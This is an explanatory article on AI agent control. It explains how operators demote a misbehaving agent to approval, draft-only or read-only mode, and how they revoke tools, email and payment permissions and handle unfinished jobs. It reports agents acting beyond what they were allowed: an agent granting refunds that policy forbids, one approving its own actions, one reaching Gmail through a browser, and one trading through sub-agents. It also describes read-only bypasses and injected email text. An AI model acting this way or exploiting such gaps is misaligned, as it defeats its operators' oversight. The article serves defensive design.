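# Demoting an AI agent to read-only or draft-only mode instead of shutting it down

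## What does it mean to demote an AI agent instead of shutting it down?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions such as searching orders, sending an email or issuing a refund. A permission is the right to use a tool, sometimes only on certain records or up to a certain sum. When an agent misbehaves, its operator can shut it down, which stops all its work, or demote it, which removes some of its permissions and leaves it in service with the rest.

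Demotion is possible because the model only produces text, including requests to use tools, and ordinary software around it executes or refuses those requests. An operator can therefore block refunds while still allowing order searches.

Government security agencies now recommend a similar approach. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to set rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and to roll back its autonomy and access after failures. It also recommends that agents stop by default when a situation is uncertain and hand the matter to a person. OpenAI's emergency procedure favours pausing the agent's activity. An automated monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous,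 and responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

### Kill switches, circuit breakers and feature flags

People who write about AI agents have loosely borrowed long-standing engineering terms for switching off all or part of a system. TechTarget defines a kill switch as a control that halts, isolates or disables an agent when it behaves in an undesired or dangerous way. A feature flag is a setting that changes what a program does without changing its code, as Hodgson (2017) explains in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*.

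A circuit breaker wraps a call to another piece of software and counts failures. Once they reach a threshold, it blocks all further calls. In the sample code from Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014), five failures trip the breaker. A more elaborate version waits a while, lets one trial call through, and resumes normal service if that call succeeds.

In practice the terms overlap. Hodgson's "kill switches" turn off inessential features, such as a panel of product recommendations, while the shop goes on selling, which is closer to demotion than to shutdown. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature that, like a circuit breaker, automatically disables an agent once it has activated on the same records too many times. A buyer therefore has to ask whether a product's kill switch stops the whole agent or only some of its functions.

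Fowler's breaker counts only failed calls. If an agent refunds the wrong customer through a working payment service, the call succeeds and the breaker doesn't trip. Demoting an agent for bad behaviour needs a trigger based on the action itself, which could come from a rule, a monitoring system or an employee who notices the mistake.

### One agent in five modes

Suppose a customer-service agent at an online shop has six tools: search the help pages, look up an order, draft a reply, send a reply, edit a customer record, and issue a refund. The first two only read information. Sending, editing and refunding are write actions, meaning tool calls that change something outside the agent. Drafting is a mild write action, since it saves text in the shop's ticket system, where staff can see it but the customer cannot.

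Suppose the agent starts granting refunds that the shop's policy forbids. TechTarget considers almost exactly this case and suggests that the kill switch might disable the agent, revoke its access to tools and halt its current sessions. The shop has milder options. At one end is full autonomy, in which the agent may use every permission it holds without asking. At the other is full shutdown. Everything between the two is a reduced mode:

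- **Approval before each action.** The agent keeps all six tools, but the software holds each write action until a person says yes.
- **Draft-only mode.** The agent looks things up and prepares messages or changes, which take effect only when a person releases them. A change that waits in this way is a staged write.
- **Read-only mode.** The agent looks things up and answers, but cannot change records, start messages to third parties or move money.

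| Tool | Full autonomy | Approval before each action | Draft-only (strict) | Read-only | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search help pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look up an order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draft a reply | Yes | After a person agrees | Yes | No saved drafts | No |
| Send a reply | Yes | After a person agrees | Staff send it | Only in a chat the customer opened | No |
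| Edit a customer record | Yes | After a person agrees | Agent proposes, staff commit | No | No |
| Issue a refund | Yes | After a person agrees | Agent prepares, staff pay | No | No |

Approval mode and draft-only mode can look identical to the employee who clicks the button, but they differ in who has permission to issue refunds. In approval mode, the agent has permission, and the software stops it to ask an employee first. If somebody turns off those prompts, the agent issues refunds without approval. In draft-only mode, the agent doesn't have permission, so if the review step fails, the refund goes unpaid.

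Working products tend to mix the modes. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows, with three settings. In "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes that the user applies, which amounts to draft-only mode. In "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. In "approve", the default, the agent can read logs and documentation and edit files inside the user's own project without approval, but it needs approval for higher-risk writes and for submitting a workflow. So "approval before each action" usually means approval before the actions that somebody has judged risky, and two products with the same label may require approval for different actions.

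### What "read-only" means for a chatbot

Read-only has a plain meaning for a database account, but it is harder to define for a chatbot, because the chatbot's answer to a customer is itself a message in the company's name. If the agent tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat when the policy allows 30, she has that promise in writing, even though no record has changed and no money has moved.

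The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has four yes-or-no hints that describe a tool: whether it modifies its environment, whether the modification is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. An order lookup would count as read-only on the first hint, and a tool that sends email would not. But the hints describe only tools, and many chatbots reply without using one, because the model's text goes straight to the chat window. An operator can remove every tool that writes and the agent will keep answering customers. CMSWire, a trade publication on customer experience, similarly distinguishes guardrails, which govern an AI system's responses, from permissions, which govern actions such as refunds and account updates. Under that distinction, removing permissions does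 not change how the agent words its answers.

The table calls draft-only mode "strict" when every answer goes to staff first. A lenient version would let the agent chat with customers and would stage only its emails, edits and refunds. Strict draft-only mode is tighter than read-only mode on what customers hear, but looser on what the agent can put into the company's systems. A shop would therefore choose strict draft-only mode if it worried more about wrong answers, and read-only mode if it worried more about junk in its ticket system. The risk of a read-only agent giving customers wrong answers mostly goes away if only employees can question it, since nothing it tells them has yet gone out in the company's name.

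### Five levels of agency

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, offer a finer scale with five cumulative levels. They work at fortiss, a Bavarian research institute for software, and wrote mainly with public bodies in mind. They define "agency" as what a system can perceive and affect, given its tools and the information it can reach. The modes above fit this scale fairly well.

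| Level of agency | What the agent can do | The shop's agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model-only | Reason, draft and summarise from the text in front of it | All six tools gone |
| 2. Internal | Use safe local tools with no access to other systems | Could check an order number for missing digits |
| 3. Read-only | Read outside sources, write nothing | Read-only mode |
| 4. Reversible writes | Create drafts, pending records and editable fields | Draft-only mode |
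| 5. Committed writes | Make final submissions, authoritative record changes and payments | Full autonomy; also approval before each action |

This scale describes what a running agent can do, so it doesn't include full shutdown. Demotion can go further than read-only, as the bottom two levels show. An agent without the order lookup cannot reveal one customer's address to another, but it also cannot tell anyone where a parcel is.

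Safin and Balta call the step from level 5 down to level 4 "write staging". The agent proposes a change, which creates a provisional record, and a separate commit makes that record authoritative. If the proposal is wrong, staff discard it and the real record stays unchanged.

Approval before each action sits at level 5 beside full autonomy because Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. A manager's approval makes a bad refund less likely to go out, but it doesn't make the money easier to recover afterwards.

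Sending a reply is hard to classify. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, a public body's agent classifies incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. They put that email at level 4, partly because the recipients can catch mistakes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists sending communications among irreversible actions, along with permanent deletion and payment. Both can be right, because an official who gets the wrong file can forward it, whereas a customer who gets a wrong promise may act on it before anyone notices. IMDA's view fits the shop's agent better. A customer-facing "read-only" agent therefore doesn't fit a single level, because its tools belong at level 3 but its answers are about as hard to take back as anything at level 5.

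### What an agent can do and how much it does unsupervised

Agency does not cover supervision, which falls under Safin and Balta's second dimension, autonomy. They take this dimension from Feng and colleagues (2025). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator commands each sub-task. An approver steps in only at failures and consequential actions. An observer can read the logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch. IMDA draws much the same distinction, using "action-space" for the range of actions an agent may take and "autonomy" for how far it decides when and how to act.

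Agency and autonomy can vary independently. Safin and Balta describe an agent with read-only agency and high autonomy, which scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard without anyone approving its steps. They also describe an agent with high agency and low autonomy, which can update records and send formal notices, but only when an official triggers each operation.

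Demoting an agent to read-only mode reduces its agency but may not affect its autonomy. The shop's agent can lose its refund, editing and email tools on Friday evening and still answer every customer who writes over the weekend, unsupervised. If the shop instead requires a person to approve the agent's actions, the agent keeps all its tools but loses autonomy.

Safin and Balta argue that reducing agency can justify more autonomy, because an agent that cannot alter a system of record has less opportunity to do serious damage. This argument is persuasive for the legislation monitor, whose readers are staff, but less so for an agent whose readers are the public. They present the trade-off between agency and autonomy as qualitative curves without measurements, so an operator cannot use it to work out how much supervision a demoted agent needs.

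Feng and colleagues list what happens after someone activates the off switch as an open question for the observer level, the top of their scale. Demotion could partly fill this gap. If the switch is the observer's only control, a minor fault and a dangerous one get the same response.

### The four containment levels of MI9

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed proposal for intermediate responses. Most of the team worked in model risk management at the bank Barclays. MI9 is monitoring and control software that sits around an existing agent, watches its sequence of actions, and responds to violations at one of four levels.

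1. **State-preserving monitoring.** The agent keeps working while the software collects more data about it and adds human checkpoints for high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent may finish its current task, but cannot start new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction.** The software revokes whole categories of tools and supplies safe alternatives or read-only versions where they exist.
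4. **Execution isolation.** The agent moves to a controlled environment where tools return realistic but inert responses, so that staff can study its behaviour without outside effects.

Tool restriction is demotion as defined here. In one of the team's examples, a trading agent starts spawning sub-agents at three times its normal rate. It loses write access to the trading tools and continues in simulation, under observation. The restriction may have to cover the sub-agents too, since the parent could otherwise trade through them.

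If the shop isolated its agent and fed it convincing fake confirmations, the agent would tell customers that their refunds were on the way. The shop would have to move its customers to someone else before isolating the agent, so they would experience isolation as a shutdown.

How severe the response is depends partly on a score called the Agency-Risk Index. Assessors rate the agent from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much it retains between sessions). With equal weights, the formula reduces to

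ARI = (sum of the twelve ratings) / 36

The result runs from 0 to 1, with cut-offs at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 that sort agents into four tiers. Agents in higher tiers face harsher containment for the same violation. In one example close to the shop's problem, a support agent starts rewriting refund policies during live chats, and its score rises to 0.71, in the third tier. (Whole-number ratings cannot produce 0.71, so the figure is only illustrative.) The response is to monitor the agent more closely and check its behaviour for drift. The agent keeps its tools, so a shop losing money by the minute might find this response too gentle.

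Wang and colleagues do not include termination among the four levels. They reserve it for critical violations that the graduated measures have failed to contain, because they argue that an abrupt stop can itself do damage. It can corrupt the agent's saved state, leave critical tasks half done, or set off unexpected recovery behaviour. A trading agent that stops mid-execution may leave the bank with unhedged positions, and blocking an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision across a whole trading desk. These worries are sensible for a bank, but they are supported by examples, not incident data. They also carry less weight for an agent that is answering a question about a late parcel, so whether reduced service is worth its drawbacks depends heavily on what the agent was doing.

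Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Google's Gemini models generated the scenarios and the event logs, and a Gemini model scored the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations on average, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools. But it stopped only about 58% of attempted violations before they were complete, while the other two stopped 12% and 2%.

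All of those figures are about catching and preventing violations. The team states that its metrics measure governance qualities, "not task success", and it did not test how well a live agent did its job in a reduced mode. On these metrics, a demoted support agent that told every customer to call back on Monday would score no worse than one that left accurate drafts for staff.

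## How are write, send and payment permissions removed while the rest keeps working?

Suppose the shop wants its agent to stop issuing refunds but keep doing everything else. To issue a refund, the model selects the refund tool from its list and writes a request to use it. The software around the model, which engineers often call a harness, checks the request and runs the tool. The tool sends the payment service a credential, such as a secret key, and the service checks whether that credential allows refunds. The shop can block the refund at any of these points. Blocks closer to the payment service are harder to get around but usually slower to change.

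### Hiding the tool from the model

Each time the harness calls the model, it sends descriptions of the available tools. Deleting the refund tool from that list is the simplest case of what Safin and Balta call tool provisioning, which covers both adding and revoking tools. They point out that the same model can have read-only database access in one deployment and write access in another.

Hiding a tool keeps the model from planning to use it, but the tool may still work. Earlier messages may mention it by name, and the model can still request it. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that companies can embed in their own software. The operator can shorten the list of tools the model sees, but a separate permission engine decides whether to allow each request, including requests for tools from outside suppliers. A company that only edits the list should check that its harness rejects requests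 for tools no longer on it.

### Refusing or limiting the call

The shop can also leave the refund tool on the agent's list and refuse some or all calls to it, which Safin and Balta call tool fencing. One form limits what a tool can reach. For example, the order lookup might find only the orders of the customer in the chat. The other form limits the values a call may contain. The shop could cap refunds at €20, or let the agent edit delivery notes but not bank details. The tool's own code checks each call, so the limit holds whatever the model writes. When only some of a tool's uses are a problem, fencing can block those and keep the rest available, while revoking the tool would remove them all.

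Nylas, a company that sells email software to developers, publishes sample code for restricting an agent's email. The agent calls a wrapper function instead of contacting the mail provider directly. The function rejects the whole message if any recipient's domain is missing from an approved list, and it stops sending after 50 messages an hour. For replies, Nylas recommends taking the recipients from the original thread instead of from the model, since text hidden in an incoming email could cause the agent to add an address. The wrapper also has a dry-run setting in which the agent composes a full message and gets back the list of intended recipients, but nothing is sent. Nylas suggests using this setting for testing before launch, but an operator could also switch it on after an incident.

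All of this works only if the agent has no other way to send mail. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that where a system enforces its rules determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block. A check on tool calls can detect that the agent has started a script, but may not detect a network connection the script then opens. To block that connection, the operator has to confine the script itself, for example in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network.

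### Narrowing the authority of a running agent

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes an operation called "Narrow" that comes very close to demotion. The agent continues from where it is, with a strict subset of its earlier permissions. If C is the set of permissions before the change and δ is the set to remove, the agent carries on with

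C′ = C \ δ

and every later check uses C′. For the shop's agent, C contains searching, order lookup, drafting, sending, editing and refunding. If δ contains the last three, C′ leaves it with searching, lookup and drafting, which is strict draft-only mode.

The design also deals with sub-agents. Tallam attaches to each agent the full chain of people and agents that delegated work to it, and its effective authority is the intersection of their unexpired permissions:

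effective permissions = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

When the main agent loses permission to issue refunds, its sub-agents lose it too, even if their own settings still list it. The same rule would stop MI9's restricted trading agent from trading through its sub-agents.

Tallam's example narrows permissions for a single tool call, when the tool's default access is broader than the step needs. A demotion would keep the smaller set of permissions in place until a person restored the rest. In both cases, the harness must be able to change permissions mid-task, and the change must reach every system that enforces them, especially the identity system behind the credentials. If the harness removes the refund permission from its own records but the payment service still accepts the old key, a script holding that key can still issue a refund.

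Tallam built and tested only the decision-making core. It reduced permissions correctly in every trial and took a few microseconds per decision. The tests did not include a live agent, so they don't show how long a change takes to reach an outside payment service or whether the agent keeps doing useful work afterwards.

### Making a database connection read-only

An agent that looks up orders needs a database connection, and many connectors have a read-only setting, but that setting may not block every change. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examined a PostgreSQL database connector that Anthropic had published as a reference example. The connector ran each query inside a read-only transaction, during which the database refuses changes. But it accepted several commands in one request, so a request could end the transaction and then make changes outside it.

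Anthropic released the connector in November 2024, and a security researcher reported the flaw eight days later. In May 2025, Anthropic fixed the source code and archived the project on the same day, but it did not update the packaged version that most people install, which still had about 21,000 downloads a week in August 2025. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user exploits the flaw simply by asking the agent to run a particular query "as is".

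Another PostgreSQL connector, from Amazon's cloud division (AWS), had a similar failure a year later. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reports that malicious text could bypass the connector's default read-only mode and run commands on the computer hosting the database. The attack worked only on databases that customers ran themselves, and only if the connector logged in with unusually broad rights. NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a third connector that did not properly enforce its read-only mode.

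In each case the connector's own enforcement failed. AWS recommends giving the connector a database account that can only connect and read, so that the database refuses any writes the connector lets through. Datadog gives similar advice but warns that, in the connector it studied, a request could still change the settings of a shared connection and make other users' queries fail, even with a restricted account.

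### Staging the write

Under write staging, Safin and Balta's third tactic, the shop's agent would create a pending refund with an amount, an order number and a reason, and an employee would commit or discard it. The agent's credential must not allow it to commit refunds, because otherwise nothing would prevent the agent from bypassing the employee.

Staging is easy where the underlying system already has drafts or pending records. Where it doesn't, Safin and Balta suggest holding proposed actions outside the system until a person commits them, which adds delay. They treat staging as independent of the other tactics, so the shop could stage refunds, cap them at €20 and remove the record editor.

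Letting the agent write and undoing its mistakes later can erase other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent's tool edit small, synthetic text files and then tried to reverse the edits. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but also erased any changes somebody else had made in the meantime. A merge kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for a person to sort out. The same problems would arise in a customer record that several employees edit. An operator can avoid them by discarding an unwanted change while it is still pending.

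### Why "read" and "write" are hard to separate

All of these techniques require somebody to decide which actions are writes. That is fairly easy for the shop's six tools. It is harder for general-purpose tools such as a shell, which runs typed commands on a computer, because the same shell can list files, delete them or email them to a stranger.

An operator could try to allow only harmless commands, but even those need close inspection. In version control, the software that programmers use to track changes to code, a command that checks the current status could run a program that came with the code. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes treating this command as read-only only if no option redirects it to another folder or configuration, the same command line does not also change folders, the command does not first create the version-control system's own files, and neither the folder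 nor its parents contain certain unverified stores of code. Some tools for managing clusters of servers have a similar problem, because their configuration names a program that runs even on a read. Strict rules protect against this, but they lead to more approval requests for unusual, harmless commands.

Browsers have the same ambiguity, since a click can open a product page or place an order. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent used it to reach Gmail without the permission it needed elsewhere. An operator who disconnects the email tool therefore also has to check whether the agent can still open webmail.

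A web fetch can leak data even if it changes nothing. To load a page, the agent sends an address to a server, and the address can include a customer's name or order history, which the server's owner then has. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorted the 69 tools of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, by hand into 44 local reads, 24 writes or outward actions, and a separate category for the one tool that fetches web pages, because of this risk.

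Waghmare and Sufi tested how well a simple read/write rule handles web fetches. They replayed recorded agent runs from AgentDojo and a customer-service benchmark, and checked where different rules would have required approval. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could link it to a particular action. A rule requiring approval for every write would have covered 18 of those actions. A stricter rule, which also required approval when the agent contacted an unapproved outside address after reading data, would have covered all 29. The 11 additional actions were all web fetches. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the stricter rule added only nine approval requests, raising the total from 1,895 to 1,904. The runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody ran the agents with the rules in force. Still, an operator who wants a read-only mode should probably treat open web access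 as a permission to send.

### Labels from the tool's author

An operator with hundreds of tools will want to rely on labels such as the Model Context Protocol's read-only hint instead of reading code, but a tool with that label can still delete files. Whoever writes the tool also supplies the hint, so the software that calls the tool must treat the hint as untrusted unless its source is trusted. The protocol's maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

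*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found labels on only 325 of 1,856 tools. Software that follows the protocol's defaults treats an unlabelled tool as able to write, destroy and contact outsiders, so switching an agent to read-only would disable harmless unlabelled lookups along with the dangerous tools. Some software applies the defaults less strictly and could let an unlabelled tool write.

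Tool descriptions can be wrong too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found mismatches in 9.93%. Most of these tools did less than described, which is a nuisance but doesn't threaten a read-only mode. The threat comes from tools that make undeclared changes to stored data. In one of the team's illustrations, a weather lookup also saves the user's search history and updates a profile.

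Even careful people disagree about the labels. Waghmare and Sufi's register sorts 536 tools into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. When they converted the protocol's hints to the same scale, 118 of 481 comparable tools landed in a different class. Their register is a draft that they prepared with AI help. When one of them reviewed 148 of its ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 matched. The 118 differences therefore don't show that the hints were wrong, but they do suggest that two competent people could demote the same agent and end up with different sets of tools.

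*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools, which found that tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent switched to read-only today may therefore lose most of what it used to do.

### Email: drafting and sending

Whether an agent can be limited to drafting email depends on the provider. Apps usually access a mailbox through OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator grant an app specific rights, called scopes, without sharing a password.

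Google has no Gmail scope for drafts alone. The gmail.compose scope allows managing drafts and sending email, and the broader gmail.modify allows reading, composing and sending. An agent that saves drafts in Gmail therefore holds a credential that can also send them.

Microsoft Graph, the interface that apps use to reach Outlook, has separate permissions for drafting and sending email. Mail.ReadWrite is enough to create a draft, but sending requires Mail.Send. Unique's Outlook Semantic MCP, a connector for AI systems, requests Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send, so a person has to send each message from Outlook. Even the more powerful Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite permission does not include sending.

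| Permission | Read the mailbox | Save drafts | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No |
| Gmail: gmail.compose | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gmail: gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft: Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft: Mail.Send | No | No | Yes |

A shop on Gmail can work around this in two ways. It can put a small service between the agent and Gmail that holds the credential and offers only a "save draft" function, much like the Nylas wrapper. Or it can give the agent gmail.readonly and keep the drafts in its own ticket system for staff to copy. The second way is clumsier, but it leaves the agent with a credential that cannot send anything.

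Mail.ReadWrite, the Microsoft permission that lets an app draft email, also lets it alter messages that have already arrived, including their subject and text. From 31 December 2026, such changes will require the Mail-Advanced permission, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). Apps will still be able to edit drafts with Mail.ReadWrite.

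That leaves a smaller gap in the review step, because the agent could change a draft's text or recipients after an employee approves it but before anyone sends it. In Gmail, a draft keeps the same identifier when an app replaces the message inside it, according to Google's *Create and send draft emails*. A review system that records only the identifier could therefore release text that nobody has read. It should record the exact message and require new approval if the message changes.

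An agent can also write to strangers without email. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists comments and invitations, along with emails, among the actions that may need extra review. An agent that has lost its email tool but kept its calendar access may still be able to send a customer a message in the description of a meeting invitation.

### Payments: preparing and completing

Payment software splits some payments into two steps, and an operator can give the agent permission for only the first. When a shop authorises a card charge, the customer's bank confirms that the money is available and usually sets it aside. The shop collects the money when it captures the charge. If nobody captures the charge, the authorisation eventually lapses. An agent that can authorise charges but not capture them could take orders overnight, and staff could collect the money in the morning.

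Authorising is still a write action. The customer cannot spend money that the bank has set aside, so an agent that authorises the same €400 charge three times can leave someone unable to pay for groceries. The shop's payment provider determines whether it can give the agent a key that can authorise charges but not complete them. If one key permits both steps, the shop has to restrict the tool so that it always requests delayed capture and rejects any call to complete the charge.

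This split does little for the shop's refund problem, because a refund sends money back to the customer. The shop would need its own record of pending refunds, as in write staging, and would keep the refund key where the agent can't reach it.

Business bank accounts often provide a better model, in which one user prepares a transfer and a second user approves it. The agent can prepare transfers by filling in the payee, amount and reference, as long as it cannot log in as the approver. The bank or the shop's software should also cancel an approval if the payee or amount changes afterwards. Changing a supplier's saved bank details should require a separate permission, since a wrong account number can redirect next month's legitimate payment even if the agent never prepares a transfer.

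Payment tools can be difficult to judge from the outside. In Waghmare and Sufi's sample of 150 tools, the reviewer left only two unrated for lack of evidence about how they worked. Both came from the payment company Stripe, one for setting up recipients and the other for converting currency.

### OpenAI's workspace controls

ChatGPT's business versions combine these layers in one product. A workspace is an organisation's shared ChatGPT account, and an app is a connection to another service, such as Outlook or Google Drive. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate controls for who can use an app, what the app can do and when ChatGPT must ask before acting.

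An administrator can let ChatGPT read a company's files but not change them by turning off write actions and leaving read actions on, for apps that support this. The approval setting called "Allow read actions" is weaker, because ChatGPT can still make changes once a user agrees. For apps without separate action controls, the administrator can only allow or block the whole app.

Apps also gain new actions over time, and the administrator can enable all of them, enable only new reads, or choose "Disable new actions". The last option is easy to misread during an incident. It affects only actions the app adds later and leaves on any write actions that were already enabled, so selecting it alone does not demote the agent.

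The provider of the connected service keeps its own record of what ChatGPT may do. OpenAI treats the provider's approval, the OAuth scopes and ChatGPT's action settings as separate checks. Granting a scope doesn't switch on an action, and tightening an approval setting doesn't withdraw access the provider has already granted. This separation is useful for a quick demotion because the administrator can turn off writing without making every employee reconnect their account. But the provider's grant remains, so anyone who switches the action back on immediately restores the agent's ability to write.

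Withdrawing the grant can also affect other apps. One Microsoft permission request may cover several apps. To remove a permission from the request, the administrator must first disable every selected action that requires it, including actions in the other apps.

The approval settings above apply to ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which organisations build for recurring tasks, are also subject to workspace policies, but each agent's builder determines which actions it can take and when users must approve them. An administrator who has tightened the approval rules for chats therefore still has to change the agent's own settings, or ask the colleague who built it to do so. After a policy change, OpenAI recommends testing with new requests, including one that should work and one that should not.

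### Taking back a permission already granted

To demote an agent, an operator must be able to withdraw permissions after granting them. Research on agents has largely neglected this. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions, mostly from research papers. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions, so users couldn't restrict an agent while it was misbehaving. Another two systems learned from the user's past decisions to allow or deny actions, but offered no way to reverse what they had learned.

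It is often hard to tell from public documents how an agent's permissions can be restricted. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 papers, manuals and other public sources on agents. Forty clearly showed how software controlled the use of tools, but only six made clear where a person or rule could stop an action, and two explained how to recover from a bad one. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so the typical product page probably reveals less. Undisclosed controls may exist, but a buyer would have to ask about them.

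Commercial agents did better than the research systems in Michael and Roesner's comparison, with some exceptions. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked". Under "needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself, and in one test it created an email draft without asking. Users could not turn off this automatic review, so only "blocked" reliably removed the permission.

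In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, a user who had granted access to a folder could not revoke it within that session. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it and could use it again when reopened. As far as Michael and Roesner could determine, users could permanently remove the access only through the operating system's controls, where those existed, or by uninstalling the app.

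## What happens to unfinished work when permissions change?

Suppose a customer returns a coat and the shop's agent starts a refund. The agent has to check the return, mark the order "refunded" in the customer record, request the payment and email the customer, in that order. The operator switches the agent to read-only mode just after it marks the order. The order now appears as refunded, but no money has moved, and an employee who looks up the order has no reason to do anything.

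Some of this damage comes from the sequence of steps. If the agent marked the order "refund pending" and changed it to "refunded" only once the payment service confirmed the transfer, the record would still be accurate after an interruption. An operator can set this up in advance.

Withdrawing an agent's permission to issue refunds leaves open what happens to a refund it has already started. Tallam treats these as separate decisions. The design has a "Narrow" operation that removes permissions, and other operations for pausing, deferring and rolling back. An operator therefore needs a rule for jobs already under way, which could be to let them finish, freeze them for a person to handle, or undo the completed steps.

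### Finish, freeze or undo

Letting the job finish pays the customer and makes the record accurate again. MI9's planning intervention follows this policy. The policy makes sense when the fault is unrelated to the job, for example when the agent has been filling the ticket system with junk. But this shop demoted its agent for granting bad refunds, and the coat refund may be one of them. The operator also has to define a job narrowly, or an agent working through 300 returns could treat the whole list as one job. If the shop lets the coat refund finish, it can leave the agent permission to make one €80 payment on that order, expiring within minutes.

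Freezing the job is a safer default for refunds. The software saves what the agent has done and puts the case in a queue for staff. The customer waits, possibly all weekend, and the record stays wrong until somebody opens the case. That person must also find out whether the payment request was sent before the demotion. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request that another service has already received. If the connection timed out, staff have to check with the payment service whether the refund went through, and should treat the €80 as possibly spent until they know. The freeze may also fail to stop every action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks and found that actions could still go through after a pause or cancellation, and that some frameworks repeated earlier steps when a job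 resumed.

Undoing the completed steps would set the order back to "returned". This works if nobody has acted on the edit, but the change may already have closed the customer's complaint or triggered an automatic email, which a rollback can't recall. Restoring an old copy of the record also risks erasing colleagues' edits, as in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. Staff or a separate program must undo the steps, because the agent has just lost permission to edit records.

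In the coat example, the shop would do best to freeze the job and have an employee correct the status to "refund pending" and decide whether to pay. A trading firm whose agent has completed half of a hedge might reasonably prefer to finish it.

### Why a demotion may not take effect at once

An agent usually proves its permissions with an access token, a signed credential that states what its holder may do and when it expires. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, usually applies its access rules only when it issues a token. The service that receives the token checks the signature, permissions and expiry time itself, without contacting Entra ID. A token issued to an agent at 5:00 may therefore still work at 5:40, even if an administrator tightened the rules at 5:10.

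These tokens last an hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Microsoft found that shorter lifetimes made services less reliable without removing the risk. It now also sends urgent events directly to services such as Exchange Online, which usually respond almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Sessions that support this system can use tokens lasting up to 28 hours, because they no longer depend on expiry to end access.

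The urgent events include disabling an account, changing its password and revoking all its sessions. These affect the whole account, so they suit a shutdown better than a demotion. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day, because Exchange and other services work from their own copies of the rules. An operator who demotes an agent by moving it to a less powerful group might therefore wait much longer than one who disables its account. Microsoft advises administrators who need the change immediately to revoke the account's sessions as well, which forces a new sign-in under the new rules.

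Much of this describes accounts for people. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* covers accounts for software. For these, the fast route works only for requests to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Microsoft's cloud manages. The fast route could help a shop cut off an agent's access to Outlook, but not to an outside payment service. The shop's own harness can cause a similar delay if it loads permissions when a session starts and never checks them again.

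Queued jobs can still run after the agent's token is revoked. If the agent queued the €80 refund before the demotion, another program may collect it later and pay it with a different credential. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the operator receives confirmation that a task has stopped, revokes its token and sees its process exit, yet a job already in the queue still goes through.

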